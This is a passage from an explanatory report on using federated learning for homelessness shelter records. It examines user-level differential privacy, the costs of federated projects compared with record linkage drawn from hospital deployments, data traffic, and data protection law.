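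The bound for someone with k records is k times the bound for someone with one if δ is zero, but it can grow much faster if δ is above zero, as it usually is in machine learning. In *ULDP-FL*, Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) calculated the bound for a typical training run with δ fixed at one in 100,000.

| Records per person | Privacy bound ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 32 | 2,100 |
| 64 | 11,400 |

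A bound of 2,100 is an upper limit, and the way of calculating it may overstate the risk, so an attacker won't necessarily learn everything about the person. But a bound that high guarantees no meaningful protection in practice. Even the lower figure from simple multiplication, 2.85 × 32 ≈ 91, is far too high to be useful.

Agencies can avoid the worst of this by combining each person's records before training. A long-term user may have hundreds of rows at a shelter that trains on one row per night, but would then have only one. Calgary's eight shelters did this, so someone known to all of them would have eight records instead of thousands. This only works if each agency can tell which records belong to the same person. Most people in Calgary's wider homelessness system had more than one profile, so duplicates would be a problem even within a single agency.

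Kato and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers all of a person's records at every agency. Their simplest method clips each agency's whole update, however many clients the agency has, and adds enough noise to hide someone who affects every agency. Nobody needs to know which records belong to whom, so the method requires no linkage. But it added so much noise that the models were inaccurate.

The paper's better method, ULDP-AVG, clips each person's contribution instead. An agency trains a separate copy of the shared model on each client's records. It clips each resulting change and multiplies it by a weight, then adds up the changes for all its clients and adds noise. A person's weights at the different agencies add up to 1, so their total influence can't exceed the clipping limit, no matter how many records they have.

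In tests on credit card, medical and image data, this method was much more accurate than the simple one at a similar level of privacy. The model still learned more slowly than one trained without privacy protection and ended up less accurate. The method did worst when there were few people and their records differed a lot, since a model trained on one person's records can fit other people's poorly. The researchers assigned the records to invented people, so the tests don't show how the method would handle real clients who move between agencies.

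### Whether the remedy requires linkage

Kato and colleagues assume that the agencies have already linked their records and given each person a shared identifier. That is awkward for a city that chose federated learning to avoid linkage, because it would still be linking records even if it got the identifiers through private record linkage.

However, the simplest version of ULDP-AVG doesn't appear to need that assumption. With eight shelters, it gives every person a weight of 1/8 at each, even if they use only one. A shelter can apply that weight without knowing where else its clients go. Someone who uses all eight has a total influence of at most 8 × 1/8 = 1 times the clipping limit, and the maximum is lower for anyone who uses fewer. The guarantee therefore holds without linking records between agencies, provided each agency has found its own duplicates.

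Linkage improves accuracy. Without it, a person who uses only one shelter has a total weight of 1/8, so most of that person's permitted influence is unused while the noise stays the same. Calgary's clients appear on an average of 1.55 shelter lists, so their average total weight is 1.55/8, or about 19%. With shared identifiers, the agencies could raise everyone's total to 1, about five times the current average. Someone with 30 records at one shelter and 10 at another would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In Kato and colleagues' tests, weights like these helped most when there were many agencies and each person's records were concentrated in a few of them, as is probably the case for shelters in most cities.

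Agencies that have not linked their records could instead assume that nobody uses more than three shelters and set every weight to 1/3. The model would learn more from each person, but the privacy guarantee would weaken for anyone who used four or more. This group is likely to include people who have been homeless for a long time and whose histories are the easiest to recognise.

Calculating the better weights creates a privacy problem because it uses the number of records each person has at each agency, and these counts show which services the person uses. Kato and colleagues designed an encrypted procedure that hides the counts from the coordinator and the other agencies. Its running time grows with the number of people and the number of model parameters. They tested it with at most 100 people, far fewer than the Calgary shelters' 50,455.

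## What a federated project costs and which permissions it still needs

Taib and colleagues argue that federated learning saves money by avoiding linkage, but they didn't measure the cost of either method. A federated project avoids some of the costs of linkage, moves others from a central team to the agencies, and adds new ones.

### Who pays for what

The *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024) compares federated learning with training the same model on centrally collected data. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wrote it with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. The tool gives no figures because costs depend heavily on the case. An earlier blog post by the unit, *Privacy-preserving federated learning* (2024), reports that organisations often struggle to describe the costs and benefits of privacy technologies, which makes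 it hard to write a business case for them.

The table sets out the main costs of a federated project and how each compares with linkage.

| Cost | Who bears it | Compared with linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Secure central store for copied records | nobody | disappears |
| Matching people and checking the matches | nobody for a horizontal split; the agencies and coordinator for a vertical one | disappears or remains, depending on the split |
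| Agreements, legal advice and ethics review | the project team and every agency | remains |
| Common definitions and data cleaning | every agency | remains, but less of it happens centrally |
| Computers, training software and IT support | every agency | new |
| Connections that stay open during training | every agency and the coordinator | new |
| Sending out the model and combining updates | the coordinator | replaces the work of a linkage unit |
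| Finding errors in records the team can't see | the project team and each agency's IT staff | harder |
| Protecting model updates | the coordinator and every agency | new |
| Software updates and retraining | the coordinator and every agency | replaces repeated data extracts |

Central computing costs fall because the agencies do the training, but total computing can rise. In the Calgary simulation, the federated model made more than five times as many passes through the data as the centralised one. The extra computing hardly matters there because an ordinary laptop can train so small a model. Ding and colleagues used a professional graphics processor at each hospital to train their model of children's scans, and one of the two machines had 754 GiB of memory.

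Skilled staff may be harder to find than computing equipment. According to the UK tool, federated projects need people who understand both machine learning and the networks it runs on, and few have experience of running such systems. The tool also notes that analysts often can't explore sensitive records freely even when one organisation holds them all, so linkage has some of the same drawbacks.

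The agencies that pay may not be the ones that benefit. *Overcoming intergovernmental data sharing challenges with federated learning* (Sprenkamp, Delgado Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes how data holders lose interest in sharing when the costs exceed their own gain. Calgary's largest shelter, which has the least reason to join, could be in that position. Small shelters stand to gain a lot but have the least money for IT support. A city that wants both to take part may have to pay their set-up costs.

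### Setting up in German hospitals

*Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed accounts of this work. It comes from RACOON, a radiology network that includes all 38 German university hospitals, each of which received a server with the same software. The researchers used these servers at six of the hospitals to train a model that outlines three signs of disease on lung scans.

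Before any training, the team had to persuade department heads to take part and find IT staff and radiologists at each hospital with time to help. It drew up a separate contract with each hospital, and further contracts so that the software's engineers could provide support on site. Some hospitals' clinical networks blocked most internet access. The team's most effective remedy was a version of the software that staff could install offline, and the least effective was long troubleshooting sessions between its own engineers, other software suppliers and hospital IT staff.

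Training then failed repeatedly. Nightly backups interrupted some runs, and mismatched graphics drivers stopped others. When one hospital lost its connection, the team had to restart the experiment. When training ran normally, the faster hospitals' machines sat idle waiting for the slowest.

Errors in the data were harder to find because the researchers couldn't look at the scans. Radiologists at three hospitals had outlined the disease by hand, while those at the other three had corrected outlines drawn by software. The researchers found some of the resulting inconsistencies only because the model did noticeably worse at certain hospitals. Bujotzek and colleagues recommend agreeing on a detailed data specification at the start and having software check each site's data against it. Shelter records would need the same care, since one shelter might count a night in a chair as a stay and another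 might not.

Some faults are even harder to notice. Another hospital project, FLIP, found that a data preparation mistake had fed chest X-rays to a model sideways. All the accuracy measures fell, but no error message appeared. Developers can rarely log in to an agency's computers to investigate. One practitioner interviewed for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* expected that researchers would have to visit at least some hospitals in person.

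The RACOON guide lists steps and problems but doesn't give the hours or euros required. It considers the effort justified because federated training did better than two simpler methods, isolated training and an ensemble. In an ensemble, each hospital trains its own model and the hospitals then average the models' predictions. This takes much less work to run than federated training, because the hospitals exchange finished models once instead of exchanging models after every round.

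The ensemble came close enough to the federated model to be worth trying first. Bujotzek and colleagues also tested a hospital that trains its own model but doesn't join the federation. For that hospital, an ensemble that included its own model beat the federated model trained by the others, and combining the federated model with its own worked best. Expanding the federation from three hospitals to six, which outlined disease in different ways, didn't improve every measure for either group. Adding an agency therefore costs money and may not improve the model.

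RACOON wasn't purely federated either. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes a hybrid network in which hospitals can also pool datasets in a secure central cloud.

### Reusing the set-up

Agencies can spread the set-up cost over several projects if they keep the system in place. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, tested this with one site in Britain and one in Thailand. For a new project, the researcher wrote one database query, adapted the model's code to the system and uploaded it. Connecting a site in the first place took substantially more effort, because staff had to install the software, pass a security review, convert the site's records to a common format and link the system to its image archive. The paper doesn't report how many hours this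 took.

It does report that the 50 rounds of training took 11.2 hours. The first round took over an hour, mostly because of one-off start-up work at the British site. Each later round lasted about 746 seconds. The Thai site needed 738 seconds and the British site 130, so the British machine was idle more than 80% of the time. Combining the updates and saving the new model took about six seconds.

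Many projects build their own software. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 107 health care studies in which 78 did so. Using existing software has risks too, because its developers may stop maintaining it. The FLIP team examined eight federated training programs and judged that four were no longer viable as open-source projects. Two of the most popular had received no changes for a year. The team has an interest in this comparison because it offers its own system, but it based its assessment on public records of code changes.

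Unmaintained software is also a security problem. In linkage, an agency can close the connection after exporting a file, but in federated learning it runs software that takes instructions from the coordinator. A security notice in August 2026 warned that an attacker who took over the coordinator's server could run code on the computers of hospitals using a common medical imaging program. Some systems reduce the risk of break-ins by having each site open the connection itself, so that its firewall can block all incoming connections, but this wouldn't help if the attack came from the coordinator's server.

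*Development and Design of FLKit* (2026), which describes a toolkit for health researchers, gives typical times for each stage of a project: one to six months for planning, including ethics and legal work; weeks to months for training; and two to eight weeks for deployment. The LAUNCHES team had also allowed about six months to get its data, but this took two and a half years. Estimates for a federated project with real records could prove just as optimistic.

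None of these projects compared the cost of linkage with the cost of federated learning for the same task. RACOON compared federated learning with simpler methods that also keep records local, and FLIP didn't train a centralised model. Taib and colleagues' claim about savings is therefore untested, though it is plausible for a city with no linked system.

### How much data travels

The cost of sending the Calgary model back and forth is tiny. Its neural network takes 12 inputs, passes them through layers of 512, 128 and 16 neurons, and produces three outputs. The total number of weights and biases is

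(12 × 512 + 512) + (512 × 128 + 128) + (128 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 3 + 3) = 74,435

At four bytes each, one copy of the model takes up about 0.3 MB. Eight agencies each receive and return a copy in each of 75 rounds, so the total is

74,435 × 4 × 8 × 75 × 2 ≈ 357 million bytes

or 357 MB. Each shelter's share is about 45 MB, which a slow connection of 10 megabits per second could carry in 36 seconds.

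This is still far more than it would take to copy the training data. The eight client lists have 78,267 entries with 12 inputs each, which is less than 4 MB at four bytes per input. Federated learning would send about 95 times as much. Its advantage for shelters is that they send model updates instead of client records.

Traffic can become a real cost with larger models. *Pub2FedIE* (2026) measured the traffic for language models that extract information from clinical notes. The three participants trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to an otherwise fixed model, and together exchanged about 90 MiB per round. They needed only one or two rounds. The table shows how much traffic different models would require with Calgary's eight agencies and 75 rounds.

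| What the agencies exchange | Size of one copy | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Calgary's neural network | 0.3 MB | 0.36 GB |
| The same network, with each parameter encrypted separately | 38 MB | 46 GB |
| An adapter like those in *Pub2FedIE* | 16 MB | 19 GB |
| A whole language model with 8 billion two-byte parameters | 16 GB | 19,200 GB |

The last row amounts to 2,400 GB per agency, which would take about 22 days on the slow connection.

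The encrypted row assumes Paillier encryption, a common method that lets encrypted numbers be added together. With a typical 2,048-bit key, each encrypted parameter takes up 512 bytes, 128 times its original size. Agencies can pack about 50 parameters into each encrypted number, which would reduce the total for Calgary to roughly 0.9 GB. The masks used in secure aggregation add much less data, because a masked number is about as long as the original. Agencies training a small model therefore don't need to leave the updates unprotected to limit traffic.

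### Permission to train

Data protection law still applies when the records stay in place. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency, treats local training itself as processing of personal data. Each agency therefore needs a legal basis for it. The agency must also tell people about the training, use no more data than necessary and keep the data secure. The briefing isn't an official policy position, but these points follow directly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any use of personal data.

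A shelter that recorded stays to manage its beds would have to show that training a model is compatible with that purpose, or find a separate legal basis for the training. This holds even if Taib and colleagues are right that federated learning avoids the need for consent to share data between agencies. Assigning a risk score to a named client is a further use of personal data, so the agencies need permission for that too.

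They also have to decide who is responsible. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Each shelter would normally be the controller of its own records. Shelters that plan the training together would probably be joint controllers, and would have to agree, for example, on who answers clients' requests to see their data. A coordinator that handles personal data only on their instructions would be a processor and would need a contract.

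The agreement should also say who checks the data. The European Union briefing warns that quality control is harder in federated learning, because nobody can compare one source's records with another's. A participant could also damage the shared model by training on false data. The usual defence is to look for unusual updates, but secure aggregation rules this out.

Federated projects also still need approvals in Canada, where the Calgary study took place. The university's ethics board approved the handling of the anonymised data even for the simulation. *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, from the Canadian research network Digital Health Discovery Platform, gives the example of a researcher in Vancouver who wants to study patients in Montreal and Toronto. The researcher must get approval from each hospital before the analysis can begin. The network says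 its technology doesn't replace the hospitals' own rules.

The FLIP project didn't need formal ethics review because all its X-rays were synthetic, but it still went through much of this process. An outside contractor reviewed the installation in Thailand for security and compliance with Thai privacy law, and both institutions had to approve their participation.

In the United States, the federal rules on computer matching apply to comparisons of records. They probably do not cover federated averaging, which compares no records between agencies. Because vertical federated learning begins by matching people, it is harder to exclude from the rules, especially if a federal agency uses the results to decide who receives benefits.

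### Whether updates and models are personal data

If a model update counts as personal data, sending it is a form of data sharing, and agencies still have to do much of the legal work they hoped to avoid. The European Union briefing says agencies shouldn't assume that updates are anonymous. At the start of each project, they have to assess whether someone could extract information about an individual from the updates. The briefing says reconstruction will probably be impossible in most cases, but in some tests, attacks on small networks trained on tabular data have recovered a large share of the records.

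RACOON classified its models as non-patient data, which let the hospitals share them. Sweden's privacy authority was more cautious about the heart failure pilot. These conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because the risk depends on the model, the number of records and who can see each update.

Who receives the data may also matter in law. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people concerned, but not for a recipient that has no realistic way of doing so. The case wasn't about federated learning, but its reasoning would favour secure aggregation, because a coordinator that sees only a sum has less chance of identifying anyone. However, the court also held that the organisation collecting the data had to tell people who would receive their data, even if the recipient couldn't identify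 them. A shelter might therefore have to tell its clients about the coordinator even if it used secure aggregation.

The finished model needs its own assessment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion on this in December 2024. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *European Data Protection Board guidance on safeguarding personal data*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or retrieve their data by querying it. The opinion also covers models developed with unlawfully processed personal data. In a federated project, one agency that had no right to train on its records could therefore create legal problems for all the others.

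British guidance reaches similar conclusions. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), which gives the regulator's perspective, advises organisations to consider attackers who can see a single participant's update, watch the model change over time or manipulate it. It says organisations should add other privacy technologies if updates risk exposing people. The cost-benefit tool warns that federated learning alone may not meet the legal duty to keep data secure.

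It also identifies possible savings. A project that moves less personal data may have a simpler impact assessment, and the ICO considers an organisation's technical safeguards when deciding on a penalty. But lawyers who have never dealt with federated learning may take a long time to agree on what protection is enough. The first project in a city is likely to face most of that delay.

### The cost of the next question

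A linked dataset costs a lot to create, but it can be used to answer many questions if its approvals allow reuse. A federated network needs a new training run for each new model, and the agencies may also have to decide again whether to take part, as they do in FLIP. In FL-Net, Süwer and colleagues' hospital system, each hospital reviews every training request, and by default at least three must agree before training starts. If eight agencies each reviewed five new models, they would make 40 separate decisions.

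Suppose linkage costs £100,000 to set up and £5,000 for each question, while a federated network costs £60,000 to set up and £15,000 for each question. (These figures are invented.)

| Questions | Linkage, total | Federated learning, total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £105,000 | £75,000 |
| 4 | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| 10 | £150,000 | £210,000 |

Federated learning is cheaper for up to three questions, and linkage is cheaper for five or more. But if regulators treat each reuse of the linked data as a new project, as they did with CHAMPION, the cost per question could rise from £5,000 to £20,000. Federated learning would then be cheaper for any number of questions, so the terms of the original approval can affect the comparison more than the technology does.

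A federated network can cheaply answer some questions that don't need a model. For example, FL-Net lets researchers count the patients at each hospital who meet certain criteria. To protect privacy, the system reports counts below 100 as zero by default and rounds larger ones up to two significant digits. Under these rules, a shelter with 2,386 clients would report 2,400, and the roughly 44 long-term users at Calgary's smallest shelter would appear as zero.

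Adding up such counts also counts some people more than once, so a city would still need linkage for an accurate count. Calgary's eight shelters would report a total of 81,100 clients, while the linked records show 50,455 people.

Federated learning has a clearer advantage when a city asks the same question every year. If the agencies' approval covers repeat runs, each run can use their current records. The CHAMPION team waited 17 months for updated data.
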